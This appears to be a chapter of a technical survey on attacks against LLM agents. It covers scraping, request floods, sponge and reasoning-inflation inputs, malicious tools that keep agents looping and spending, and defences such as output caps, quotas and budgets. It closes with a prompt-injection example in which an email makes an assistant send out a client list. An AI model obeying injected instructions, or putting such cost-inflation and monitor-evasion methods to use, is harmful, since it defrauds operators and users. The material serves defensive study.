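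Decoy records can also help detect a crawler from its whole series of questions. *MemPot*, a defence for agent memory, adds records that a crawler's questions are likely to retrieve and ordinary questions are not. It detects crawlers with a sequential probability ratio test, which updates the evidence after every question. Suppose a crawler's question retrieves a decoy 30% of the time and an ordinary question 1% of the time. Each retrieval then multiplies the odds that the user is a crawler by 30, and each question without one multiplies them by about 0.7 (0.70/0.99). If the operator acts once the evidence favours crawling by 99 to 1, two retrievals are enough even with six misses in between, because 30² × 0.707⁶ is about 112. The decoys must be harmless because an honest user will occasionally receive one.

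Only a permission check protects a single sensitive record; caps and decoys do little. A competitor who wants one rival's discounts may need only a few answers, far fewer than any workable cap allows.

### Agents as scrapers of other services

Data crawling can also mean using an agent to collect data from elsewhere. A user might tell an agent to gather every listing and price from a property website whose owner forbids this. The agent works as intended and its operator may notice nothing unusual, but the website's owner loses control of the data.

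A simple scraping program is often easy to recognise because it may request hundreds of pages a minute in a fixed order and ignore the pictures. An agent that operates a browser loads complete pages and clicks through them, sometimes in the user's own account. It also makes scraping easier for people who cannot program. A conventional scraper may stop working when a website changes its layout, but a model can usually read the new page.

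Opening many pages quickly is weak evidence that an agent is scraping a website. Someone looking for a flat may ask an agent to compare 60 listings, which it opens within minutes. A competitor copying the site may have an agent do the same. The traffic can be identical because the two users differ in what they do with the results afterwards. If the agents run on a provider's servers, many users' requests may come from the same network addresses, so blocking one scraper can also block honest customers.

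A company that supplies data through a tool may see even less. Suppose a publisher sells market reports to the operator of a research agent, and the operator retrieves them all with one access key. The publisher can count 2,000 retrieved reports but cannot tell whether they went to 500 of the operator's customers or to one. Only the operator can enforce a limit for each customer, unless the contract requires it to send a customer identifier with every request.

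Websites can apply the same cap on distinct records to each logged-in account, but not to visitors on pages that require no login. If an agent identifies itself, a website can admit it on agreed terms, but this doesn't stop agents that stay anonymous. The agent's operator is often best placed to notice scraping because it can see both the user's request and the pages the agent opens. The operator could slow down a scraper by limiting how many pages of one website the agent opens for each user. This limit would also interrupt some legitimate research, so the operator needs a way for users to show that they have the website's permission.

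## How do floods of requests and costly inputs exhaust the model behind an agent?

An attacker who wants no data can still use an agent's input interface to make the agent slow, unavailable or expensive to run. The load on the model is the number of requests per second multiplied by the computation each request takes. Flooding increases the number of requests, and sponge inputs increase the computation per request.

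Suppose the wholesaler's chatbot runs on a server that can generate 10,000 tokens per second. Customers send 10 requests per second and an average answer takes 500 tokens, so they use half the capacity. The wholesaler allows each account 10 requests per minute. An attacker who wants to fill the other half with ordinary questions must send another 10 requests per second, which takes 60 accounts. With questions that take 30,000 tokens each, a single account can use the remaining 5,000 tokens per second without exceeding its limit. The amplification factor, which is the computation needed to handle the attack input divided by the computation needed to handle a comparable ordinary one, is 60 in this example.

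Honest customers face delays before the server is full. In the simplest model of a queue, a request takes on average 1/(1 − *ρ*) times as long as it would on an idle server, where *ρ* is the share of capacity in use. The factor is 2 at half load, 10 at 90% and 20 at 95%. Real servers work on many requests at once, so the numbers differ, but delays still rise steeply near full capacity.

If the wholesaler rents the model instead, the attack raises its bill. At the Fable 5.2 price of $40 per million output tokens, an ordinary 500-token answer costs two cents and a 30,000-token answer costs $1.20. The single account above would cost the wholesaler $17,280 a day. Security engineers call this denial of wallet. Providers also limit how many tokens each business customer can use per minute. An attacker who uses up the wholesaler's limit shuts out the wholesaler's customers, even if the provider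 has plenty of capacity left.

### Flooding

Attackers often flood a service from a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, because limiting requests from each network address does little against thousands of addresses. Systems with several agents give attackers more targets. Many have a central dispatcher, an agent that receives every task and assigns it to a specialised agent. If an attacker floods the dispatcher with tasks, the specialised agents sit idle. Rejecting the false tasks also costs money if the dispatcher has to call a model to recognise them.

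A botnet could instead target the agent on which the rest of a workflow depends. Suppose every order passes through five agents, four of which can handle 100 orders a minute while the stock checker can handle only 20. Twenty false requests a minute to the stock checker would do as much damage as 100 to any of the others. An outsider may not know which agent is the slowest. Both attacks are threat scenarios based on how such systems are built, not on measurements.

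Attackers can also use agents to create a flood, by getting many of them to request the same web page again and again. As with scraping agents, if the page's owner blocks them, honest users may be blocked too. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that slow models down, describes an experiment on agent-based flooding called Mobius Injection. A single message set off repeated agent activity that multiplied the calls at one agent by up to 51. In a network of agents, it multiplied the response time that 95% of requests stay within by up to 229. These figures don't show whether an outside service failed.

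Most defences against flooding belong at the stage before requests reach the model. The operator can require a login, discard duplicate tasks with ordinary code, and give each customer a separate queue at the dispatcher. To protect third parties, the operator can limit the total number of requests its agents send to any one website. That limit would also slow down honest users when thousands want the same page, such as on the day concert tickets go on sale. Fetching the page once and sharing the copy avoids some of this delay.

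### From sponge examples to long reasoning

Shumailov and colleagues introduced "sponge examples" in a 2021 paper. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, summarising an early version, quotes their observation that inputs of the same size can make a neural network use very different amounts of time and energy. One reason is that some hardware saves work by skipping zeros, so an input that produces fewer zeros inside the network takes more work to process. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) gives their result as roughly a 30-fold increase in energy and delay on language models whose internals they could access. Shumailov and colleagues also slowed a commercial translation service from about a millisecond to several seconds with a single input. Gu and colleagues mention a later attempt that could not reproduce the original results, so the factor of 30 is not settled.

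Later attacks made the model produce longer output. A language model writes one token at a time until it produces a marker that ends the text, and every token requires another pass through the model. NMTSloth, an attack on translation models, delayed this marker by changing as little as one character of the input. The attack increased processing time on ordinary processors by between 85% and 3,153%. Much of the weakness came from high limits on output length. Of 1,455 public translation models, 1,370 set the limit between 500 and 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs.

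Engorgio, an attack on LLMs, made answers 2 to 13 times longer, usually to more than 90% of the length limit, but it relied on access to the model's internals. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Engorgio's inputs on ten models without access to their internals, and the answers were on average shorter than those to ordinary factual questions.

Reasoning models are a more dependable target for attackers because they write out intermediate steps before answering, and they tend to write more when a problem appears harder. Providers bill these steps as output and often hide them from the user. An attacker can therefore raise the cost without using strange text, and the visible answer can still be short and correct.

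### Three attacks on reasoning

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) studies an external attacker who edits a page or file that an agent retrieves, adding unrelated work that the model does along with the user's task. In the most extreme result, OpenAI's o1 model used about 7,440 reasoning tokens per question instead of 160 (46 times as many) and still answered every question correctly. The user would see nothing wrong except perhaps a delay.

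The bill grows less than the reasoning does, because the operator also pays for the input and the visible answer. Gu and colleagues give a formula for this dilution in processing time, which also applies to money. If one part of a task normally accounts for a share *f* of the total and an attack multiplies that part by *A*, the total grows by a factor of 1 + *f*(*A* − 1). In the 46-fold result, the retrieved texts were very short, so reasoning made up most of the cost. If output costs five times as much as input, as with Fable 5.2, the bill would grow about 34-fold. In another test, o1 read about 7,300 tokens of web text per question, and the attack multiplied its reasoning by 13. Reasoning was only 27% of the normal cost there, so the bill would grow about fourfold.

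Coding agents showed a similar range when Kumar and colleagues altered files that the agents read. Reasoning rose by up to 2.8 times in Claude Code, 4.3 times in Codex and 12.7 times in OpenCode, though the finished programs still passed all their tests. More capable models were no better at resisting the attack. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 2.3 times as many reasoning tokens under attack as Claude 3.7. This comparison does not account for how much more the newer model reasons on ordinary tasks.

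Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkTrap*, considered an attacker who can use a model but has no access to its internals. Their inputs made eight models, including commercial ones, produce answers of about 4,000 tokens, the limit the researchers had set. Finding such an input cost less than 50 cents in each case they priced. Inputs found for one model seldom worked on unrelated models, so an operator under attack might get some relief by temporarily switching models.

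They tested commercial services only for answer length and measured the damage on servers they had permission to overload. One of these servers ran a small model on four consumer graphics cards from 2018. At 10 attack inputs a minute, it ran out of memory after about 80 inputs, and many requests failed or timed out. In the worst case, throughput fell to 1% of normal. These results are good evidence about a company running its own small server, but weak evidence about a large provider that can spread the same inputs over thousands of processors.

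ReasoningBomb also needs only ordinary access to its target, though Liu and colleagues first trained the attack using an open model's internal activity. They measured an average of 18,759 output tokens across ten models, which they describe as six to seven times the number for ordinary queries. They also report a ratio of 286.7, but this is the output length divided by the length of the attacker's input, so it is not an amplification factor.

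Even the factor of six to seven depends heavily on which ordinary requests the attack is compared with. The attack produced 16 times as many tokens as short factual questions, 4.4 times as many as a set of reasoning puzzles, and only 1.6 times as many as math competition problems, so a server may have trouble distinguishing it from legitimate hard questions.

| | OverThink | ThinkTrap | ReasoningBomb |
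|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Agents and chatbots that read outside content | Models that anyone can query | Models that anyone can query |
| Access assumed | Can edit retrieved content and query the same or a similar model | Can send queries and read answers | Can send queries; an open model for preparation |
| Amplification factor | Up to 46 in reasoning tokens | 50 to 100 in tokens, according to Gu and colleagues; the experiments on commercial models measured length against a cap | 6 to 7 in output tokens |
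| Effect on other users | Argued but not measured | Slowdown and failures on the researchers' own servers | Throughput halved in a simulation |

### What output caps achieve

An output cap stops the model after a fixed number of tokens, including hidden reasoning. It doesn't depend on detecting an attack, so attackers can't get around it by rewording their requests. It also limits the amplification factor to the cap divided by the length of an ordinary answer. If the wholesaler's answers average 500 tokens, a cap of 4,000 keeps the factor at or below 8. An instruction to reason briefly doesn't guarantee a limit, because the model may not follow it. An output cap doesn't limit the compute used to read a very long input, so input length needs a separate limit.

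Liu and colleagues simulated how different caps would affect a server that handled one request at a time in order of arrival. Honest users asked short factual questions, and the attacker sent 10% of all requests.

| Output cap (tokens) | Honest requests per minute, no attack | Honest requests per minute, under attack | Attacker's share of computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 9.65 | 6.90 | 27.4% |
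| 8,000 | 8.69 | 5.73 | 43.0% |
| 16,000 | 7.89 | 4.36 | 57.2% |
| 32,000 | 8.52 | 4.28 | 64.3% |

Lower caps helped, but even the lowest left honest users with 28.5% less throughput. At the highest cap, attacks that made up only 1% of traffic took 20.7% of computing time. These figures are approximate. On a server that handles one request at a time, honest throughput should fall by about the attacker's share of computing time, but at the highest cap it fell by 49.8%, not the expected 64.3%. The setting also favours the attacker, because any long answer takes a lot of computing time compared with answers to short factual questions.

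A cap on tokens per request protects a server only if the server can handle the total load when every request reaches the cap. On the small server in the ThinkTrap experiments, a cap of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference, and a cap of 256 still allowed a marked slowdown. Only a cap of 128 tokens, or about 100 words, kept the service stable.

Strict token caps hurt users with long but legitimate tasks. The competition problems took an average of 11,926 tokens, so a cap of 4,000 would stop a typical one about a third of the way through. If the model is still reasoning at that point, the user may get no answer, although someone has already paid for the tokens. A retry under the same cap would probably waste the same number of tokens again.

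An agent's operator can avoid some of this by capping the tokens for each kind of task, for example at 2,000 for a question about a delivery date and 50,000 for the analysis of a contract. When a task reaches its cap, the program can save the work and ask the user whether to continue. This interrupts a runaway answer, and an honest user only has to click to continue. The program must ask the user directly, because otherwise text in a retrieved page could give the approval.

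### Quotas and fair scheduling

A token quota limits how many tokens an account can use, however many requests it spreads them across. If the wholesaler allows each account 20,000 tokens a minute, an attacker needs 15 accounts, instead of one, to fill the spare 5,000 tokens per second. The quota has to count hidden reasoning, whose length nobody knows in advance, so the program can reserve the full output cap from the account's allowance when a request starts and return the unused part when it ends.

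The same quota would block an honest request that needs 30,000 tokens. Letting unused allowance accumulate, for example up to 200,000 tokens, solves this for a customer with an occasional long task. Someone who works on such tasks all day would still need a higher quota, perhaps at a higher price. An attacker with many accounts can also save up allowances and use them all at once, so the operator needs a limit on total use across accounts as well.

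That overall limit can shut out legitimate users who have not logged in. Gu and colleagues tested an image-recognition service that sent difficult pictures to a larger, shared model. Quotas for each source did not contain an attacker with many identities. Adding an overall limit cut the 99th-percentile response time for honest requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the service then refused 52.1% of legitimate requests for the larger model from users who had not logged in, up from 2.8%. The percentages would differ for an LLM agent, but its operator would face the same choice between slowing everyone down and refusing people it cannot identify.

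Fair scheduling limits how long one request can hold up the others. In the version Li and colleagues tested, the server generates up to 1,024 tokens for a request, saves its state and moves on to the next one in the queue. An ordinary 500-token answer finishes in its first turn, while a 30,000-token answer needs 30. This kept the service running when a single user attacked it. The server had eight specialised processors and ran a much larger model than the one in their first experiment.

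Long tasks from honest users became slower because they had to wait between turns. This delay occurs mainly when the server is busy, so scheduling is less disruptive than a cap that cuts answers off regardless of load. The defence was weaker when several attackers sent long requests at the same time, because each request took its own place in the queue. Giving turns to accounts instead of requests would stop an account from gaining time by sending more requests, but an attacker with many accounts would still get many turns.

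### Why detectors miss fluent inputs

A detector tries to recognise computation-heavy inputs before the model does much processing. The kind that needs the least computation measures perplexity, which is how unlikely a piece of text is according to a language model. Scrambled words have higher perplexity than a normal sentence. This method worked against early sponge inputs, which often looked like gibberish.

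*SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) compared a perplexity filter with other detectors on four attacks. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. The filter scored between 96 and 99 on three attacks that contain meaningless text, but only 36.5 on AutoDoS, whose inputs are entirely fluent. The perplexity of AutoDoS inputs was close to that of legitimate ones, so no threshold could separate the two well.

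Their own system, SHIELD, first compares an input with known attacks and searches it for known fragments. If it finds nothing, another LLM judges whether the input is meant to waste computation. When an attack gets through, the system adds it to its collection and revises the judge's instructions. SHIELD scored 100 on AutoDoS and at least 95 on the other three. However, the judge takes 1.6 seconds per query, and nearly every honest user would have to wait for it because honest inputs rarely match a known attack.

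The four attacks used to test SHIELD did not include ReasoningBomb, so these scores do not show that SHIELD would stop it. Liu and colleagues tested ReasoningBomb against a perplexity filter combined with an LLM judge, which together flagged only 0.2% of the inputs. Adding a second judge that read the first 2,000 tokens of the output raised the total to 1.6%. The same detectors flagged 1.1% of the runs on ordinary competition problems, so they could hardly distinguish these from attacks. An LLM judge that looks for waste will find few signs of it in a coherent, difficult puzzle.

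If attacks are rare, even an accurate detector would flag mostly honest requests. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but also flags 1% of honest requests. About 10 of every 11 requests it flags would be honest. These are likely to be long or unusual tasks, because they most resemble attacks. Sivaroopan and colleagues set a cautious threshold for this reason. It is therefore better to move flagged requests to a slower queue than to refuse them.

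The judge is also a model that reads the attacker's input, so it can be attacked in the same way. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that made such safety models use 13 to 63 times as many tokens. The SHIELD paper suggests a tight token limit for the judge, which hardly affects honest users because the judge only has to return a verdict.

Three products that screen for malicious instructions also failed against OverThink, flagging none of its inputs because the added text contained nothing harmful. Having another model rewrite the retrieved text kept reasoning to at most 1.5 times the normal amount, but accuracy was 40% to 50%, compared with 60% without an attack or a defence. These accuracy figures are rough. In the same test, accuracy under attack with no defence was 100%, which suggests a small or uneven sample.

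Kumar and colleagues also suggest using only the user's question to set how much the model reasons, before it reads any outside content. A question about when a parcel will arrive needs little reasoning, whatever a web page contains. They did not test this idea. It would work less well when a user asks an agent to solve the problems in an attached exam paper, because the request does not show how hard the problems are.

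## How can one input keep an agent working and spending?

An output cap limits the cost of one call to the model, but an agent may call the model dozens of times for a single request. An attacker can raise the bill by adding steps to a task, even if every answer stays below the cap. The agent also rereads its context at each step, so the cost per step rises as the context grows.

### How cost grows with the number of steps

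Suppose an agent starts with a context of *c* tokens, and each step adds *d* tokens of tool results and model output. The agent reads *c* tokens at the first step, *c* + *d* at the next, and *c* + (*n* − 1)*d* at step *n*. Over *n* steps, the total input is

*nc* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula in *Persistent Billable State*. With *c* = 5,000 and *d* = 2,000, ten steps use 140,000 input tokens and 50 steps use 2,700,000. Five times the steps use about 19 times as many input tokens, because the accumulated tokens grow with the square of the number of steps.

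At the Fable 5.2 price of $8 per million input tokens, the ten steps cost $1.12 and the 50 steps $21.60. Prompt caching reduces this to about $0.21 and $1.34, excluding any charge for storing the cache, so five times the steps cost only about six and a half times as much. The cost of rereading still grows with the square of *n*, but reread tokens are billed at a fortieth of the normal price, so rereading costs more than new content only after about 80 steps.

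### Repeated useless actions

An agent can get stuck in a loop without any attacker, for example when a tool keeps returning an error. In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) provoked such loops deliberately. Their attacks made agents repeat an action until they reached their step limit, or carry out harmless actions unrelated to the task. In several scenarios, more than 80% of tasks failed. The attacks worked best when placed in the user's own request, so the attacker needed no malicious tool. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since agents of that period often failed even without an attack. The study measured how many tasks failed but didn't measure cost, so it gives no amplification factor.

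*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) studies loops in agents that still complete the task, so no failure alerts the user. The victim is a software company that sells subscriptions to an agent and pays for the agent's model calls. The attacker is a customer who can also submit tools for the agent to use. The attack exploits the agent's decision about when to stop. The attacker asks the agent to confirm that a background process has finished, and the submitted tool reports accurately on that process. If other activity prevents the process from finishing, the agent may keep checking long after it has done the real work.

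The attack needs both the tool and the request. In one test with a Qwen model, the agent made four tool calls with the tool and an ordinary request, and seven with the request but without the tool. With both, it made 40 calls and stopped only when it reached the test's limit on model turns. A company that reviews tools and requests separately could therefore approve both. Four software scanners and a language model reviewed 22 tools from the study and flagged none of them.

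The largest increase was in one set of tasks with Claude Sonnet 5, where requests to other software rose from 29 to about 2,720, a factor of 94. Across five sets of business tasks, the average factor was about 10, ranging from 4 for Sonnet 5 to 19 for Qwen. These factors partly depend on the limits the researchers chose. For example, a rise from five calls to 200 is a factor of 40, but the agent was limited to 200 steps and might otherwise have continued. Yu and colleagues also selected the tasks and simulated the background processes, so the results show that such increases are possible but not how often they would occur.

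### Long tool chains that end in a correct answer

An attacker who controls a tool can make the agent do extra work before the tool delivers its result. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The malicious servers led the agent through several calls, each requiring a long output, before they returned the correct data. The experiments ran six models in a simulator on 464 requests that normally need only one tool.

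Under attack, the agents wrote an average of 57,000 to 90,000 output tokens per request, depending on the model and the set of requests. One call was limited to 16,384 tokens, so an attack on a single answer could not have reached these totals. Between 76% and 96% of the attacked runs went through the long chain and still ended in a correct answer. Without an attack, the agents answered 84% to 100% of requests correctly. During the attacks, other work on the same server slowed to about half its normal speed.

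The highest amplification factor was 658, from 87 output tokens to 57,255, but the bill would grow much less because it also covers input tokens. If the ordinary run also read 10,000 input tokens, output would account for about 4% of its cost at Fable 5.2 prices. Producing 658 times as much output would then raise the bill about 28-fold, plus the cost of rereading that output at later steps.

*Clawdrain* (Dong and colleagues, March 2026, since revised) tested a similar attack outside a simulator. The researchers installed a malicious add-on in their own copy of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and ran it with three commercial models. The attack used 2.7 to 16.4 times as many input tokens as ordinary requests. One reason for the smaller factors is that a real assistant starts with a large context, including the instructions of every installed add-on. Ordinary requests already used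 13,000 to 61,000 input tokens, so the same amount of extra work produces a smaller factor.

The models often wrote a short program to produce the long text that the add-on called for, instead of writing it out themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro never wrote more than 1,273 output tokens, yet it had the largest increase in input because it kept rereading its context. A defence that only checks for long outputs would miss most of this cost.

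Clawdrain also shows how much caching can help. In the strongest version of the attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 5.1 times as many input tokens as usual, but most of the extra tokens came from the cache. If reused tokens cost a fortieth of the normal price, as with Fable 5.2, the input bill would only slightly more than double. Caching did not limit the increase in this way with Gemini, where new and reused tokens both rose about 16-fold. The task also failed in the Claude run, so at list prices the user would have paid about a dollar for no answer, compared with 19 cents for an ordinary request.

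### Bulky content that stays in the context

A tool result can also be expensive just because it is long. If a tool returns *r* unnecessary tokens at step *i* of an *n*-step task, the agent processes them again at each of the remaining *n* − *i* steps. For example, 20,000 unnecessary tokens that arrive at step 2 of 30 add 560,000 input tokens. These cost $4.48 at Fable 5.2 prices without caching and about $0.27 with it.

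Zhang, Xia and colleagues studied an attacker who takes over the results of a tool the operator has already approved. The tool's name and description stay the same, so checking them again does not reveal the attack. In a small test with GPT-5.5, a tool added 400 unnecessary tokens to its first result, and each of the agent's three later calls to the model contained about 400 extra tokens. When the tool padded every result, the excess grew from about 400 tokens in the first of these calls to about 800 in the second and 1,200 in the third, as the formula predicts.

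The study's most striking figure, 14,293, is the total input of an attacked session divided by the input of that session's first call. This ratio is large for any long task, so it is not an amplification factor. In the example without an attack at the start of this section, it is 28 after ten steps and 540 after 50. When Zhang, Xia and colleagues compared attacked and ordinary four-step sessions, the attacked ones cost between 0.9 and 1.3 times as much.

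The damage can be much greater when the tool also gets the agent to continue. Half of the attacked sessions with known prices cost more than $0.71, and the most expensive cost $3.40. No ordinary session cost more than $0.03, but those sessions had a different task, so the ratio between the costs is not a reliable measure of the increase. Across models and attack types, sessions with more steps generally had larger increases in input.

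### Filling memory and disks

Ordinary requests can exhaust an agent's memory or disk space as well as its tokens. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) searched 20 popular open-source agents for flaws that allow this and found 36 in 16 of the agents. Fifteen of the flaws have entries in CVE, the public register of security flaws. The attacker only needs to be able to send requests to the agent.

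Some agents had no effective size limit, so one request could load more data than the server's memory could hold. Others never deleted what they had stored. One agent limited the number of requests per session and stopped each download after 30 seconds, which limited a file to about 300 megabytes. But it kept the files when the session ended, so about 34 such downloads would fill a 10-gigabyte disk, the default size in the tests. A larger disk would only take longer to fill, so the remedy is to delete files at the end of a session and limit the total storage for each account.

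The search cost an average of $44 in model use per agent, so developers can afford to run a similar check on their own software.

The next table compares what the attacker needs in each study. The increases are not comparable with one another, because they measure different things.

| Study | What the attacker needs | Largest reported effect | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Tan and colleagues | Ordinary input | Over 80% of tasks failed | Not a measure of cost |
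| Zhou and colleagues | A malicious tool server | 658 times the output tokens | The same requests with an honest server |
| Dong and colleagues | A malicious add-on | 16.4 times the input tokens | Ordinary requests to the same assistant |
| Zhang, Xia and colleagues | Control of an approved tool's results | 1.3 times the cost | Ordinary sessions of the same length |
| Yu and colleagues | A customer account and a tool that the company accepts | 94 times the requests to other software | The same task without the attack |
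| Luo and colleagues | Ordinary input | Memory or disk exhausted in 16 of 20 agents | Not a measure of cost |

### Why a correct answer hides the attack

Suppose the bookkeeper asks her assistant when a parcel will arrive, and the assistant calls a tracking tool 40 times instead of once before giving the right date. She has no reason to complain. Her employer pays the bill, which may combine thousands of requests into one monthly total. A test that only checks whether answers are correct would also count this run as a success.

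Safety monitors usually look for harmful content or signs that the agent has abandoned its task, and these attacks produce neither. Zhou and colleagues asked the attacked models to judge their own behaviour and had two safety models read the full record of each run. Each of these checks flagged less than 3% of the attacks. A perplexity filter did no better, because the malicious tools' text was as predictable as that of benign tools. Attacks that lengthen an agent's reasoning are similarly hard to detect. *OTora* (2026) reports up to ten times as many reasoning tokens with nearly normal accuracy.

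The extra work shows up in the number of calls, the waiting time and the token count, but whether the user notices depends on the interface. According to Dong and colleagues, a chat window may display every repeated tool call, while a terminal may show only a brief progress message and a scheduled task may show nothing. The operator can see all of this in the logs and compare each run with earlier ones of the same kind. This comparison is less useful for tasks that vary a lot, since forty calls would stand out in a search for a delivery date but might be normal for a market report.

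### Step limits

The simplest defence is to limit the number of steps an agent can take. Most of the common software kits for building agents offer such a limit, but developers sometimes leave it out or put it in the wrong place. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 loops without an effective limit across 47 of them. Their scanner finds only loops that are visible in the code, so the true number is probably higher.

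One of these loops was in Bisheng, an open-source platform for building agents. Each time the model requested another web search, the program added the result to the context and called the model again. The code had a command to exit a loop, but it only ended a smaller loop inside the main one, so the program kept running until the model stopped requesting searches.

A limit also has to count the work that one step starts elsewhere. If an agent may take 20 steps, each step may start a helper agent with its own limit of 20 steps, and the program tries each call up to three times if it fails, one request can lead to 1,200 model calls. A single counter for the whole task, shared by all helpers and retries, prevents this.

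Low step limits also stop legitimate work. Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested a limit of five consecutive steps with tools on 60 legitimate tasks that needed eight to 12 steps, and it interrupted all of them. When they applied the limit only if the context was growing unusually fast, it interrupted none. Together with their other controls, this version still stopped all 41 recorded attacks in their collection.

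When a loop waits for something to finish, defining "finished" more clearly can help more than lowering the limit. In the OverServe test that reached 40 calls, Yu and colleagues changed the tool so that it checked only whether the updates known at the first check were complete. The agent then stopped by itself after 22 calls, even though newer updates were still arriving.

### Budgets for tasks and tools

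A step limit counts a step that reads 2,000 tokens the same as one that reads 200,000. A budget in tokens or dollars accounts for both the number of steps and their size. Zhou and colleagues found that budgets and call limits kept the cost down but seldom prevented the attack, which used up most of what the limit allowed. Like an output cap, a budget therefore only limits how much an attacker can waste.

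The operator can't set the budget close to the ordinary cost, because some honest tasks are expensive. Zhang, Xia and colleagues gave 24 long honest tasks a fixed budget of $0.10 each, and only 13 succeeded. Nine of the other 11 ran out of money with one of their ten stages left, so the operator would have paid almost the full price for no result. When each task could receive up to $0.16, released as the program confirmed each completed stage, 22 of the 24 succeeded. The study did not test a fixed budget of $0.16, so the higher total may explain most of the improvement.

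The program also has to check the budget before each call, because otherwise one very long answer can exceed the budget before anything stops it. In the same study, a control that reacted after the money was spent let costs reach at most $0.105 against a budget of $0.10. The overrun could be larger with a more expensive model. Reserving the full cost in advance, as with a token quota, avoids the overrun.

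A separate budget for each tool can keep one bad tool from using up the budget for the whole task. Each tool's budget should also cover rereading its results, which may use far more than reading them once. If the parcel tracker exhausts its budget, the assistant can tell the bookkeeper that tracking is unavailable and still answer her question about the invoice. A tool that searches legal archives may need a hundred times the tracker's budget, so a single limit for all tools would be too strict for some or too generous for others.

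Per-task budgets don't limit how many tasks an attacker can start, so the operator still needs account quotas. The operator also needs a rule for retries, since a user who gets no answer will probably ask again, which gives the same malicious tool a fresh budget.

### Trimming tool results

Trimming reduces the cost of every later step by keeping less of each result in the context. The program can cut a long result, replace an old one with a summary, or store the full text elsewhere and let the agent look up a passage when needed. However, the agent may need the part that was removed.

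Zhang, Xia and colleagues compared three policies on two providers' models: keeping every result, deleting old ones, and replacing old ones with short lists of facts. Ordinary code extracted the facts, so the lists required no extra model calls. On tasks where old results kept accumulating, keeping everything cost 21% to 36% more than the other two policies, even after allowing for caching. On 12 tasks that required information from earlier steps, the agents succeeded at only 2 when the program deleted old results. With the lists of facts, they succeeded at 10 or 11, about as many as when they kept everything.

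It is best to trim a result before it enters the context, because changing it later loses the caching discount on everything after the change. But trimming early is riskier, since it is less clear at that point which facts the task will need. Ordinary code extracts facts well from an invoice, which has fixed fields, but less well from a long email, where the important sentence could be anywhere.

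Operators cannot rely on tool providers to guard against these attacks. Zhang, Xia and colleagues examined the full code of 95 randomly chosen public MCP projects and found a relevant safeguard in only 17, one of which limited cost. When they reported the problem to the maintainers of MCP's Python software development kit, they were told that the application running the agent is responsible for limiting what goes back into the context.

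### Bounded Autonomy

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these defences. Before the agent starts, the program divides the task into a fixed set of subtasks. Each subtask gets a single token budget, based on the cost of similar honest work, and the agent can't get another by retrying or changing its plan. The program reserves the maximum cost of every model call in advance. It checks the business records to decide whether a subtask is complete, rather than trusting what the agent or a tool reports. It then passes only a short set of facts to the next subtask.

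If a subtask runs out of tokens or gets stuck, the program can continue it with tokens from a separate reserve. All subtasks share this reserve and nothing refills it, so total token use stays below a fixed cap as long as the program counts tokens correctly.

The researchers tested the framework on simulated customer service and similar tasks, and compared it with an agent that had the same subtasks but none of the protections. The table shows the results for a Qwen model at the highest intensity of each attack.

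| Condition | Tokens per task, unprotected | Tokens per task, protected | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 179,400 | 179,800 | 76% | 76% |
| Bulky content in several results | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% | 43% |
| One very large result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 3 points higher than protected | 3 points lower than unprotected |
| Repeated false errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% | 48% |

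The framework reduced token use by 22.5%, 76.9% and 5.1% in the three attacks. These reductions differ mainly because the attacks increased token use by different amounts. Without the framework, one very large result made the agent use five times its normal number of tokens, while false errors added only about a fifth. With the framework, all three attacks raised token use by 15% to 18%.

The protection did little harm to honest tasks overall. With a DeepSeek model, the agent completed slightly more of them with protection (86%) than without (83%). But in the Qwen tests, success on retail tasks fell from 69% to 64%, and telecom tasks used 9% more tokens.

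The protection reduced task completion more clearly under the heaviest attack with bulky content, from 57% to 43%. Some of the tokens saved there may belong to work that the agent never finished. Without the reserve, the protected agent completed only 21% to 31% of tasks on average under the three attacks, compared with 55% to 64% with it. A hard budget with no way to resume would therefore have kept the bill low but let the attacker stop most of the work.

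The attacks followed fixed patterns and did not adjust to the budgets, so an attacker who knew the budgets might do more damage. The framework also needs tasks that the operator can divide in advance and check against reliable records. Paying an invoice is such a task for the bookkeeper's assistant, because the accounts show whether the payment went through. If the bookkeeper asks it to find out why a supplier's prices have risen, no record shows when the research is complete. The operator can still set a budget for that task, but has to let her look at the answer so far and decide whether to spend more.

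## How do commands hidden in text take over an agent's task?

Task hijacking redirects an agent's work to the attacker's purposes, rather than just wasting it as denial of service does. Prompt injection does this using only text, which either a user types into the conversation (direct injection) or a third party places in content that the agent retrieves (indirect injection).

Suppose the supplier who wrote to the bookkeeper is a fraudster. The email contains an ordinary question about an unpaid invoice, followed by an instruction to send the company's client list to an outside address. When the bookkeeper asks her assistant to answer the email, its text enters the model's context. The model should use the text only as material for a reply, but it treats the instruction as part of its task and requests the client list, then the tool for sending email. The program carries out both requests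 because the bookkeeper's account permits them. The outgoing message looks like any other from her in the mail server's records.

*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) divides such an attack into four stages. The attacker places the text (injection), the agent collects it along with everything else on the page (perception), the model mistakes it for a legitimate instruction (interpretation), and the agent causes the harm by acting on it with its full privileges (execution). The attacker acts only in the first stage and needs no password or programming error, just somewhere to post, such as a comment section.

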